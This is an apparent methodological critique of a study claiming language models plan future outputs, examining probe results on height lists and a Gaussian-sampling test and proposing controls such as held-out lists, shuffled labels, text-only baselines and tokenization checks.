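The method comes from work on ordinary text. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how well the tokens after the next one can be predicted from a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, a 2021 model. Their best method inserted the state into an unrelated run of the model, after a short prefix trained to draw out this information. It identified the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only pairs of neighboring tokens. Linear probes, which are closer to what Yan and colleagues used, were right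 about half as often as the best method.

Pal and colleagues looked no more than four tokens ahead, counting the next one, and tested only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly. Only about 24 of the 1,000 test positions ended in a number. The best method got a third of those right, but there were too few to show whether numbers are harder to predict.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict coarser information much further ahead. They read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small neural networks to predict properties of the whole answer, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps in a math solution and which animal would appear in a story. The predictions beat simple baselines, and many still did when the same networks were applied to a different set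 of prompts for the same task.

Dong and colleagues followed two of these properties through the answer and found that accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and rose again near the end. The high start does not fit easily with the idea that planning is weakest just after a human-written prompt, but the two results are hard to compare directly. The animal's name gets closer with every token, whereas Yan and colleagues kept the distance fixed. A model could also settle on a type of animal early without settling on any exact later word.

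Both these earlier studies tested their probes on examples not used in training. Yan and colleagues describe R² as a measure of how well the regression fits and don't mention separate test lists.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found a short horizon in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, which did use separate test problems. They probed models during written reasoning on 12 kinds of task, including deciding whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. On that task, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then passed 90%. On easier tasks, early states sometimes gave a rough indication of the answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly work from one step to the next. The simplest explanation for the short horizon in the counting task is that the model hasn't worked out the answer yet, which doesn't assume that it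 changed its plan.

*Where's the Plan?* found that linear probes predicting ordinary text eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from how common each token is, in every layer of three models. An R² near 0.8 at the same distance therefore suggests that the height lists are far more regular than prose, although R² and token accuracy are different measures.

Dong and colleagues also used greedy decoding. For sampled text, where the same hidden state can lead to many continuations, they suggest training the probe to predict either the average outcome over several samples, such as ten, or the whole distribution of outcomes. In the height task, predicting the distribution would show whether a hidden state encodes the spread of later heights as well as their center.

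## Checking whether the prediction needs a plan at all

A high R² shows that a hidden state carries information about a later height, but the model need not have planned that height. The score could also be high because each height depends on the one before, the list has begun to repeat, the starting value influences every later height, or the probe has fitted noise. These explanations predict different patterns, and a researcher can test most of them using only the written lists.

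### Heights that follow from their neighbors

Suppose a program writes each height by keeping 80% of the last height's distance from the average, m, and adding a random amount:

next height = m + 0.8 × (last height − m) + noise.

The program remembers only the last height and has no plan. Neighboring heights have a correlation of 0.8, and heights k places apart have a correlation of 0.8^k. R² is the square of the correlation, so the last height accounts for this share of the variation k places later:

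R²(k) = 0.8^(2k).

That comes to 0.64 for the next height, 0.26 for the third and 0.01 for the tenth. A probe that recovered only the last height would therefore show the steep decline with distance that Yan and colleagues interpret as short-term planning.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that models trained to follow instructions rarely repeat a number within a "random" list, even when asked for independent guesses. Each number therefore depends on all the earlier ones. If a model lists the numbers from 0 to 10 without repeats, the first ten numbers determine the eleventh. A check that compares only neighboring numbers would miss most of this dependence.

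A constant correlation between neighboring heights doesn't explain why prediction improved along the list. If the correlation were 0.8 throughout, R² for the third height ahead would stay at 0.26, but in Llama it rose to nearly 0.8. Reaching 0.8 would take a correlation of about 0.96. The correlation would have to strengthen as the list grew, for instance because the model began with large jumps and settled into small steps. A researcher can check this by computing the correlation between neighboring heights across all the lists, separately at each position.

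### Lists that begin to repeat

Once a list of heights starts repeating 168, 175, 162, 180, anyone who has seen one cycle can predict the rest. Loops could also produce the rise in R². Suppose a probe predicts looping lists perfectly and the others with an R² of 0.26, and that the heights in both groups have the same average and spread. The overall R² is then 0.63 if half the lists loop and 0.93 if nine in ten do.

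Greedy decoding makes loops more likely. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes a feedback effect in which each repetition makes another more probable, and greedy decoding cannot escape the loop because it follows a single path. In *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a prompt repeated one short sentence, and the probabilities of the repeated tokens quickly leveled off at a point where the repetition was almost certain to continue. In *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025), text from two models became periodic at low temperatures, with an abrupt change at a temperature of about 0.8. When models repeatedly reworked their own sentences under greedy decoding in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), they usually reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle within a few rounds.

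An experiment with coin flips comes closer to the height task. In the paper *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 models lists of flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The models continued short lists with random-looking flips, but switched sharply to repeating the pattern when the lists were longer. Of the 64 possible six-flip continuations, the three that matched the pattern came to take most of the probability.

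Bigelow and colleagues explain the switch as Bayesian inference. The context contains evidence for either a random process or a fixed rule, and the model changes its behavior when the rule becomes the better explanation. Yan and colleagues give a similar account, but in theirs the inference ends in a faithful plan instead of a loop. However, the researchers supplied the repetition in the coin-flip experiment, whereas the model would have to start it in the height task.

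The height lists may not loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found little looping in several instruction-trained models, and both models in the height task are instruction-trained. The cause of loops is also unsettled. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetitive training text with others based on copying mechanisms in the trained network.

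The quickest check is to print the lists and look for loops. A short program can also search each list for the smallest number p where every height in the last 20 equals the one p places earlier. Autocorrelation, the correlation between a list and a copy of itself shifted by k places, also detects approximate loops, because it returns toward 1 whenever k is a multiple of the loop's length. A researcher can then refit the probe using only the part of each list before the loop begins. If R² no longer rises, loops probably caused the original rise.

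If every list ended in the same loop at the same point in the cycle, there would be no differences between lists to predict, and R² would be meaningless. It therefore helps to report how much the heights vary at each place.

### The starting value

Each list has its own starting value, which stays in the context for the model to use at any later point. If the starting value's influence fades, as in the simple program above, prediction would be easiest at the beginning of the list, the opposite of what Yan and colleagues found. The starting values range from 151 to 220 cm, with a standard deviation of about 20 cm. If the program's heights would otherwise settle to a standard deviation of 7 cm, R² for the third height ahead begins at about 0.75 and falls toward 0.26.

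Unlike this program, a language model can look back at the start of the list at any point, so the starting value's influence need not fade. A high starting value might keep the whole list high, or it might determine which loop the list ends in. One test for this is to predict each later height from the starting value alone. A stricter test is to fit the probe to lists sampled with the same starting value.

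### Thousands of features and 69 lists

At each comma, the probe has 69 examples and thousands of hidden-state entries per example. Even if no entry were related to the later heights, some would correlate fairly strongly with them by chance. Among 4,096 unrelated and independent entries, two or three would typically have a correlation of 0.4 or stronger with the heights across 69 lists.

The LASSO penalty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With scaled entries and heights that have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the penalty excludes an entry considered on its own only if its correlation with height is below 0.03. Chance correlations across 69 lists are typically around 0.12, so about four in five unrelated entries would pass. LASSO can then combine dozens of them, so an R² near 1 on the lists used for fitting is weak evidence. Yan and colleagues mention no separate test lists.

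Overfitting alone should raise the score by a similar amount at every comma, since each regression has 69 examples. But it could still make the score rise from one comma to the next if the lists diverged, because a fixed penalty has less effect when heights vary more.

The remedy is to fit the probe on 68 lists, predict the one left out, and repeat until every list has had its turn. The score is then

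held-out R² = 1 − Σ (actual − predicted)² / Σ (actual − average)²,

where the average comes from the lists used for fitting. Unlike R² on the fitted data, this can be negative, which means that the probe did worse than guessing the average.

When the regression pools examples from many places, the test set must consist of whole lists. Neighboring hidden states in one list are often similar, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and the test data. Greedy decoding can also cause leakage between lists. Lists that start at 170 and 171 might soon converge and continue almost identically, so holding out only one of them would do little to prevent the leak. If the 69 lists ended in only five different loops, they would supply about five independent examples for the later places, and the researcher should hold out each group of similar lists together.

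### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A second guard against overfitting is to pair each hidden state with the later height from a different list and refit the probe. The shuffled pairs contain no real relationship, so the refitted probe's R² shows how well it can score by chance. Repeating the shuffle 1,000 times gives a range of chance scores to compare with the real one.

In a pooled analysis, the shuffle should swap heights only between lists that are at the same position. Otherwise a probe could beat the shuffled version just by detecting how far along the list it is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed this problem in the same versions of Llama and Qwen that Yan and colleagues used. Its probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. States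 from earlier in the chain succeeded more often, so position alone helped predict success. The study therefore shuffled the labels within each position. The real probes still scored higher, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5.

Control tasks test whether a probe is powerful enough to learn an arbitrary rule. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. A probe could succeed only by memorizing the label for each word. The researchers subtracted the probe's accuracy on this task from its accuracy at identifying parts of speech, and called the difference selectivity.

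| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes identified parts of speech almost equally well, but the neural network was also good at memorizing random labels, so its success was weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, warns that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether a probe has relied on irrelevant patterns.

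For the height task, a researcher could assign a random number to each possible height, such as 203 to 170 and 158 to 171, and train the probe to predict the number assigned to the last height written. A high score would show that the probe can memorize a lookup table. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that pure memorization is the best strategy for a control task, so the control differs in kind from the real task. It is therefore better to treat the control score as a measure of the probe's power than to subtract it from the real R².

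Even with these precautions, probes can give an unclear answer. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on sequences from an artificial grammar, then gave a probe, a small neural network, all the hidden states from the opening part of a sequence. The probe clearly beat chance only when it predicted the next token. When it predicted later hidden states instead, its errors were about the same however far ahead those states were. The researchers considered the results inconclusive because both the input and the hidden states to be predicted contained very many numbers, and a more powerful probe might have memorized quirks of the data.

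They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To estimate it, they compressed the hidden states into a few hundred codes and counted how often the codes occurred together. In the grammar task, the information about later states fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In a path-finding task, it stayed high, and the opening states held more information about the second step of a short path than about the first.

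This method avoids training a probe to predict a chosen target, but it doesn't rule out serial dependence. The program that remembers only its last height still produces mutual information when the noise follows a bell curve: 0.74 bits with the next height, 0.22 with the third and 0.01 with the tenth. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

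### Information that is useful now and later

Even if a probe passes every test so far and recovers information about later heights, the model may have computed that information only to choose the next height. For example, if the model keeps track of recent heights being around 180, this helps it write the next height and also helps a probe predict later ones.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes breadcrumbs from pre-caching. Breadcrumbs are results a model computes for the current prediction that also happen to help with later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is useless for the current prediction because it will be needed later. In ordinary training, an error at one token also adjusts the computations at earlier tokens, which rewards pre-caching. The researchers blocked these adjustments to earlier tokens to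 create "myopic" models, which can benefit from breadcrumbs but whose training doesn't reward pre-caching.

The first test was an artificial task in which a model sometimes had to add up the sines of the ten previous inputs. A small model with ordinary training learned to compute each sine when the input arrived, before it needed the sum. When 30% of the answers required the sum, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic version. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

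Ordinary text gave a different result. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 per token with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. The 0.12 gap means the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average. A model that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got most of the benefit of earlier text without pre-caching. The researchers concluded that breadcrumbs explained most of the small model's behavior, but they found more pre-caching in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The two models in the height task are larger still, so pre-caching is a real possibility there.

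A model can also pre-cache information without planning a particular number. For example, it might store the average of the list so far for later use. One way to look for a more specific plan is to give the baseline the next height as well as the earlier ones. If the hidden state then adds nothing to predictions of the third height, the information it contained was probably about the next height.

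### Predicting from the written numbers alone

The most important check is to predict the later heights from the numbers already written, without using the hidden state. The probe could provide evidence of planning only if it predicts those heights better than a simple regression on the written numbers.

A text-only baseline can predict some models' coin flips much better than others'. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked six models to flip 20 coins and used LASSO to predict each flip from the previous seven, along with features such as how often the flips had alternated. They tested the predictions on held-out data. The best possible average squared error is 0.25 for a fair coin and slightly above 0.24 for flips that people make up. Most of the models were easier to predict than people, especially at low temperatures. In one comparison, the error was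 0.149 for Llama 3 and 0.248 for Llama 3.1. If heads and tails are about equally common, these errors correspond to R² values of about 0.40 and 0.01. GPT-4 alternated so strongly that after a single heads it gave another heads a probability of 0.001.

The same study shows how a probe can mislead. Van Koevering and Kleinberg trained probes on hidden states from four smaller models to predict the next flip. For Llama-3.2-3B, the probe was right 89.1% of the time at layer 0 and 88.1% at the last layer, and accuracy also changed little with depth in the other three models. Layer 0 is normally the token's entry in the lookup table, before the network has combined it with any other token, so a probe there can use only the current token. Later layers could use the whole list and any plan, but they barely improved the prediction. Someone who saw only the 88.1% from the last layer might take it as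 evidence of planning, when the model's tendency to alternate would explain it.

Layer 0 could serve as a ready-made control in the height task if the researcher reads it at the height itself. Reading it at the comma would be useless, because every comma has the same entry in the lookup table.

Comparing the scores of two separate predictors can also mislead, since a hidden state might carry exactly the information that the text-only baseline lacks and little else. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore fit one probe to the baseline alone and another to the baseline and hidden state together. Applied to the heights, the quantity of interest is

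gain = R²(written numbers + hidden state) − R²(written numbers).

If held-out R² is 0.70 with the numbers alone and 0.75 with the numbers and the hidden state, the hidden state adds 0.05, even if it scores 0.72 by itself.

A gain still doesn't prove that the model has a plan. Hewitt and colleagues compare a hidden state to a decrypted document, which contains no more information than the encrypted version but is much easier to use. The network may only have computed an average or its position in a loop, which a linear regression on the raw numbers could not do. A good baseline should therefore include the last ten heights, their average, the latest change, the starting value, the heights already used and the height one loop-length back. A small neural network trained on the written numbers would be a stronger baseline.

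No baseline is perfect, though. With greedy decoding, a copy of the language model could read the text and reproduce every later height exactly, and no hidden state could improve on that. The size of the gain from using hidden states always depends on how powerful the baseline is, so researchers need to report both.

In other tasks, the gain from using hidden states has ranged from substantial to almost nothing. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the hidden states from a prompt and the first 48 tokens of an answer to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier given only the same text, and the uncertainty range for the gain ran from 0.032 to 0.206. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness over simple features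 of the prompt by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) classified steps in written reasoning and found that hidden states beat the text overall in all three models. For one type of step, which tends to use stock phrases, the text did slightly better.

### An order for the checks

Someone repeating the height task could proceed as follows:

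1. Print the lists, mark where any loops begin and count how many different endings there are.
2. Measure the spread of heights and the correlation between neighbors at each place.
3. Hold out whole lists, keeping similar ones together, and choose the LASSO penalty without using the test lists.
4. Repeat the analysis with shuffled labels and with a control task.
5. Fit the text-only baseline, add the hidden state and report the gain at each comma, with an uncertainty range.
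6. Repeat step 5 using only the heights written before any loop.

The uncertainty range matters because 69 lists is a small sample. If the true R² were 0.5, estimates from samples of that size would commonly fall between about 0.33 and 0.67, even for a predictor fixed in advance. Generating several hundred lists with a model of this size takes little compute, though with greedy decoding the prompts would have to vary.

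### How Yan and colleagues could reply

Yan and colleagues could point out that their account predicts their main result, a rising score, while several of these explanations do not. Constant serial dependence would give a flat score at a fixed distance, and a fading starting value would give a falling one. Overfitting affects every comma and the number of examples never changes, so neither would explain the rise.

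There is also a fair objection to the text-only baseline. A model that planned a smooth list would write heights close to their neighbors, so the serial dependence that the baseline uses to predict heights might itself result from a plan. A gain of zero over the baseline therefore would not rule out planning. Researchers would then need experiments that change the hidden state, such as activation patching, to test for it.

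The reply doesn't rule out loops or serial dependence that strengthens along the list, since both predict the same rise. Yan and colleagues do not report how many of their 138 lists ended in a repeating pattern, or how well the earlier heights alone predicted the later ones. Their R² curves therefore fit both a model that gradually settles on a plan and one that gradually falls into a routine. These two possibilities predict different results for the heights written before any loop. If the hidden states contain a plan that the written numbers don't reveal, the probe's gain over a strong text-only baseline should grow along that part of the list. If the model is only falling into a routine, the baseline should improve as fast as the probe, leaving little or no gain.

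## Measuring the bias of the first number with the Gaussian-sampling test

In the Gaussian-sampling test, Yan and colleagues' second experiment, a model sees numbers drawn from a bell curve and continues the list. The first numbers it generated were often biased, usually too low, and the average then recovered. This fits the Bayesian account, in which the model's training outweighs the prompt at first, but simpler causes could produce the same pattern.

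### The procedure

The first half of the experiment goes as follows:

1. Choose a mean, μ, from 50, 30, 10, 0, -10, -30 and -50.
2. Draw 64 whole numbers from the bell curve that Yan and colleagues write as N(μ, 10).
3. Put them in a prompt that asks the model to continue sampling integers from the same distribution, separated by commas and with no other text. The prompt doesn't name the distribution or give its mean.
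4. Let the model write 64 more numbers, the first-generation numbers.
5. Do this 100 times for each mean, with fresh samples each time, and average the numbers at each place in the list.

The initial bias is the average of the 100 first numbers minus μ. The table gives standard errors in brackets. A standard error is the typical amount by which chance alone would move the average.

| Mean (μ) | Llama, first number | Llama, bias | Qwen, first number | Qwen, bias |
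|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.70 (1.12) | -6.30 | 49.23 (0.49) | -0.77 |
| 30 | 29.41 (0.96) | -0.59 | 27.10 (0.56) | -2.90 |
| 10 | -1.91 (1.04) | -11.91 | 8.51 (0.69) | -1.49 |
| 0 | -9.63 (0.53) | -9.63 | -4.35 (0.54) | -4.35 |
| -10 | -14.53 (0.53) | -4.53 | -14.26 (0.53) | -4.26 |
| -30 | -31.84 (0.67) | -1.84 | -29.52 (0.57) | +0.48 |
| -50 | -47.67 (0.87) | +2.33 | -50.86 (0.52) | -0.86 |

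Llama's bias was larger than chance would readily explain at six of the seven means, and Qwen's at four. Twelve of the 14 averages were below μ. Over the next few numbers, the averages moved toward μ, sometimes overshot it, and then settled close to it.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the model is "aware of the correct response sequence from the outset" and actively corrects its biased start. But random draws have no single correct sequence, and a model could infer the distribution from the 64 samples and still write a poor first number. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar gap in simulated survey answers. Models kept giving a single answer when asked to respond as a person would, but they could accurately describe the spread of answers. A researcher could ask the model for the average of the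 64 samples before it writes any numbers of its own. A correct reply would show that the model had inferred the center of the distribution, but not that it had worked out a sequence.

### Whether 10 is the standard deviation or the variance

Yan and colleagues don't say whether the 10 in N(μ, 10) is the variance or the standard deviation. Statisticians usually put the variance there, which would make the standard deviation √10, or about 3.2. Many programming tools use the standard deviation instead. The choice changes how serious the bias is, since Llama's miss of 9.63 at a mean of 0 is about one standard deviation if 10 is the standard deviation and about three if it is the variance.

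The standard error of an average of 100 numbers is their standard deviation divided by √100, so multiplying each reported standard error by 10 gives the standard deviation of the first numbers. For Llama, this is 11.2, 9.6 and 10.4 at means of 50, 30 and 10, and between 5.3 and 8.7 at the other means. For Qwen, it ranges from 4.9 to 6.9. If the variance were 10, a model that matched the distribution would have a standard error of about 0.32, but all 14 reported values are at least 1.5 times that.

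So 10 is probably the standard deviation, though a model might also spread its numbers too widely. The six numbers in the published example prompt don't settle the question, because their standard deviation is about 20, which fits neither reading. Anyone repeating the test should state the standard deviation explicitly.

### A pull toward one favorite value

The calculations in this part and the next two are not in Yan and colleagues' paper. They use the paper's averages and standard errors and assume a standard deviation of 10.

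Yan and colleagues describe the first numbers as biased toward negative values around -30. The simplest Bayesian version of this is a model that expects numbers near some value m before it sees any samples. If that expectation counts for as much as k samples, then after 64 real ones

bias = w × (m − μ), where w = k / (k + 64).

With m at -30, a pull of w = 0.3 matches Llama's bias well at means of 0 and 10. This pull corresponds to an initial expectation as strong as about 27 samples. That isn't absurd, given that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Same Answer, Different Future* that the same version of Llama began coin-flip tests with an expectation as strong as 14 flips.

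This kind of pull must get stronger as μ moves away from m. Going from a mean of 10 to a mean of 30, Llama's bias should have grown from about -12 to -18, but it shrank to -0.6. That is a change of 11.3 in the wrong direction, about eight times its standard error. No choice of m and w removes this mismatch, because the formula is a straight line in μ and Llama's biases zigzag.

Yan and colleagues could reply that their prior covers whole lists and need not have one center. A model might expect some lists to stay near zero and others to contain only positive numbers. Samples around 30 would then fit the second kind and be pulled very little. That is possible, but a prior that flexible could fit almost any set of biases. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure the prior separately, for instance by running the same prompt with no samples, then with two, four and eight.

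### Too many minus signs

Another possibility is that the model opens with a minus sign too often. At a mean of 0, about half the true draws are negative. If Llama always wrote a minus sign and otherwise got the sizes right, its average would be

-10 × √(2/π) ≈ -8.0.

The actual average was -9.63, so extra minus signs could account for most of the bias at that mean. Llama's standard deviation of 5.3 also fits this explanation, since it is closer to the 6.0 expected if draws were always negative than to the 10 expected if they were correct.

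For other means, let q be the share of first numbers with a minus sign. The average is then

q × (average of the negative draws) + (1 − q) × (average of the positive draws).

At a mean of 10, negative draws average -5.25 and positive draws average 12.88. Llama's average of -1.91 therefore requires a minus sign 82% of the time, but only 16% of true draws are negative. The table shows the same comparison for every mean.

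| Mean (μ) | Llama's bias | Bias from a 30% pull toward -30 | Minus signs in true draws | Minus signs needed to explain the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | -6.3 | -24 | 0% | 12% |
| 30 | -0.6 | -18 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | -11.9 | -12 | 16% | 82% |
| 0 | -9.6 | -9 | 50% | over 100% |
| -10 | -4.5 | -6 | 84% | over 100% |
| -30 | -1.8 | 0 | 99.9% | over 100% |
| -50 | +2.3 | +6 | 100% | cannot explain it |

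Where the table shows more than 100%, the average would be slightly too high even if the model chose a minus sign every time. The shortfall is nearly the same (1.6 to 1.8) at means of 0, -10 and -30, so the sizes were probably a little too large as well.

Unlike the single pull, this explanation accounts for the result at a mean of 30. About nine in ten prompts at that mean would contain no negative number, so nothing in the list would suggest a minus sign, and Llama's bias was close to zero.

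Minus signs do not explain Llama's miss at 50. An average of 43.70 would require a minus sign in about 12% of runs, and those runs would be far enough from the rest to raise the standard deviation to about 19, but the reported standard error implies 11.2. Llama may instead have favored particular numbers, such as those from 42 to 47 that Coronado-Blázquez found it preferred. Minus signs do not explain Qwen's miss at 30 either, because enough of them to cause it would have made the spread more than twice as wide as it was.

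*Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on subtractions with negative answers. Before instruction training, the models often gave the right size but left out the minus sign, even though a probe on the last layer could identify the answer's sign with at least 99% accuracy. After instruction training, most of the models got over 90% of these problems right. These errors were missing minus signs, so they don't explain Llama's surplus. They do give some support to the idea that a model's state can contain a correct answer that its output lacks.

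The direct check for extra minus signs compares the probability the model gives the minus token just before the first number with the share of negative numbers among the 64 samples. Reading this probability takes one run of the network per prompt. If the two values agree and the first number is still too low, extra minus signs are not the cause.

### Why the first number could have a surplus

Tokenization could produce too many minus signs at the first number but not at later ones. A chat reply normally begins without a space, so its first token would be a minus sign or the start of a non-negative number. Every negative number begins with the same minus token, while Llama has separate tokens for 0 to 999, which split the probability of a non-negative number among many tokens.

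Suppose Llama's probabilities exactly match a bell curve with a mean of 0. The minus sign would then have a probability of 48%, and the most probable alternative, the number 0, would have 4%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would give the right share of negative numbers. At a temperature of 0.6, which Gu and colleagues used for Qwen3 models, the share would rise to 86%. Greedy decoding would produce a minus sign every time.

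In Qwen, every non-negative number starts with one of only ten digit tokens, so the minus sign has a smaller advantage. At the same temperature, Qwen would write a minus sign 75% of the time. That is close to the 77% that would produce its average of -4.35 if the numbers had the right magnitudes, though a low temperature would also shrink the magnitudes.

From the second number on, each number follows a comma. Every non-negative number then begins with a space, and every negative one with a space joined to a minus sign, so the two openings have nearly equal probabilities. At a temperature of 0.6, the share of minus signs would be about 47%. The bias would vanish at the second number without any planning or correction by the model. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a related problem in its review of earlier work: errors at the first token often arise because a model's probability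 is spread over several ways of writing an answer.

This explanation doesn't fully account for Llama's results. At a mean of 10, a temperature of 0.6 would raise the share of minus signs from 15% to only 33%, well short of Llama's 82%. It would also narrow the spread of positive numbers from 10 to about 7.7, but Llama's spread was 9.6 and 11.2 at the two highest means. Either Llama's own probabilities already favored the minus sign, or something else was involved. Yan and colleagues don't state the temperature for this experiment. Repeating it at a temperature of 1 would remove the effect.

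### The switch from user to model

The first number probably also follows a change of speaker. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers train chat models on text in a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens separate messages. If Yan and colleagues used this layout, the 64 samples were in the user's message and the model's first number opened its reply. Their paper doesn't say whether they did, but both models are chat versions. Each later number follows one the model has just written in the same message.

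This switch can change a prediction considerably. Li and colleagues showed models a record of coin flips and measured the probability they gave to heads on the next flip. They placed the cue "Next outcome:" either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Qwen3-8B's prediction followed the record only when the cue was in the reply. With the cue in its reply, Qwen3-32B gave heads a probability between 0.87 and 0.99 after 64 flips, largely regardless of how many had been heads. Its initial bias was strong despite plenty of evidence, in a test where it had only one outcome to predict.

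In *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), models had to name a tool. They tended to begin by repeating the cue instead of giving the answer when the same prompt went through a chat template rather than as plain text to complete. In the Gaussian test, a reply might similarly open with a bracket or a few words, so the researcher needs a rule for which number counts as the first.

Moving the last ten of the 64 real samples from the user's message to the start of the model's reply, and having the model continue from there, would test Yan and colleagues' account. The model would still have written none of the numbers in the context, so on their account the next number should still be biased. If the switch of speaker or the missing space causes the bias instead, the bias should disappear.

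The switch can't explain everything, because the bias was often smaller when Yan and colleagues used the same prompt with the model's own numbers as the samples.

### Does the recovery need a plan?

Researchers have shown that language models can learn a distribution from examples without planning any output, by reading the models' next-token probabilities instead of letting them write. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) did this for coin flips in several models, including Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-trained version. With no examples, every model favored heads. Three example flips brought the predictions much closer to a biased coin's true rate, though even 100 didn't remove the error. *BayesBench* (2026) also found that predictions moved in the right direction over 100 flips. Smaller models often stayed too close to even odds, while larger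 ones often became too confident.

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density estimation with LLMs*, came closer to the Gaussian test. They gave models lists of two-digit numbers drawn from a known distribution, with no instructions, and read the whole predicted distribution for the next number. To get the probability of 61, for example, they multiplied the probability of a 6 by the probability of a 1 after it. LLaMA-2 13B started with nearly equal probabilities for everything between 0 and 100 and came close to the true bell curve within 200 numbers, even when the curve was narrow. Liu and colleagues imitated much of this behavior with a standard statistical method that places a small bump at each observed number and adds them up.

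More examples therefore improve a model's predictions even if it has no plan. But that alone doesn't explain the recovery in the Gaussian test, where the model sees 64 samples before it writes anything. By its fifth number it has seen only four more, and the first of those is biased. A model that learned from its own numbers in the same way would be more likely to keep the bias than to lose it. Even an ideal Bayesian's predictions would not shift on average as it added its own draws. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

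The extra numbers could have more influence than their count alone would give them, because models don't weigh all examples equally. Gupta and colleagues fitted a rule in which each new flip reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a constant factor. The factor was 0.47 for the instruction-trained Llama, giving it an effective memory of about two flips, compared with about eight for the version without instruction training. Layout also matters. When Li and colleagues added 16 new flips to a record of 64, Llama's prediction changed clearly if the new flips had their own labeled line, but not at all if they continued the record's line. Both effects could give the model's latest numbers unusual influence, but that would still spread the initial bias to later numbers unless something counteracted it.

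A better explanation that doesn't involve planning is that the model has learned the distribution from the 64 samples, but the first number's position causes the bias. Each later number follows a comma and another number, as in the examples, so ordinary next-number prediction works.

A model could also copy the samples in the Gaussian test, which would make its average match theirs almost perfectly. When Li and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B a record of flips and asked it to write 16 more, it repeated the record's first 16 flips in 217 of 240 attempts. Llama did so in only 20. Researchers can check for copying by searching the output for runs of several numbers that also appear in the prompt.

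### The overshoot

Yan and colleagues emphasize the overshoot because a model that goes past the right average seems to be making up for its earlier error. It may well be compensating, but it can do so by reading what it has already written. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for one random digit at a time and showed it all its previous digits. Each digit tended to be on the opposite side of the average from the last ten or so. In the Gaussian test with a mean of 0, Llama's first number averages -9.63. If Llama shifted each number by a fifth of the previous number's error, in the opposite direction, its second number would average about +1.9, and the overshoot would fade over the next few numbers.

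A researcher can test for this compensation by comparing the 100 runs at one mean. If the model compensates for what it wrote, the runs with the lowest first numbers should have the highest second numbers. The researcher can also replace the biased first number with one close to μ before the model continues. If the overshoot remains, the model is not responding to the error in the text, and some other cause, possibly a plan, becomes more likely.

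### Controls for a repeat of the test

The most useful control is to remove negative numbers by adding 150 to every sample. This leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged, and when the original mean is 0, nearly all the shifted numbers have three digits and start with 1. That removes the choice of sign and, for Qwen, most of the choice of first digit. If Llama's first number still averages about 10 below the mean, the minus sign did not cause the bias.

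A second control drops the chat format and gives the model a plain list that ends in a comma and contains no instructions, as Liu and colleagues did. This is worth running on both the chat models and their base versions (the same models before instruction training), because instruction training also affects random choices. Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit from 0 to 9 and measured the first-token probabilities. Qwen3-8B assigned 66% probability to a single digit, while its base version assigned each digit between 5% and 14%. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) likewise found that instruction-trained models matched target distributions less well than their base versions on every task it tested. If the bias appears only in the chat versions, the mismatch between human writing and the model's own language is a less likely cause, since the base models are also given human-written text.

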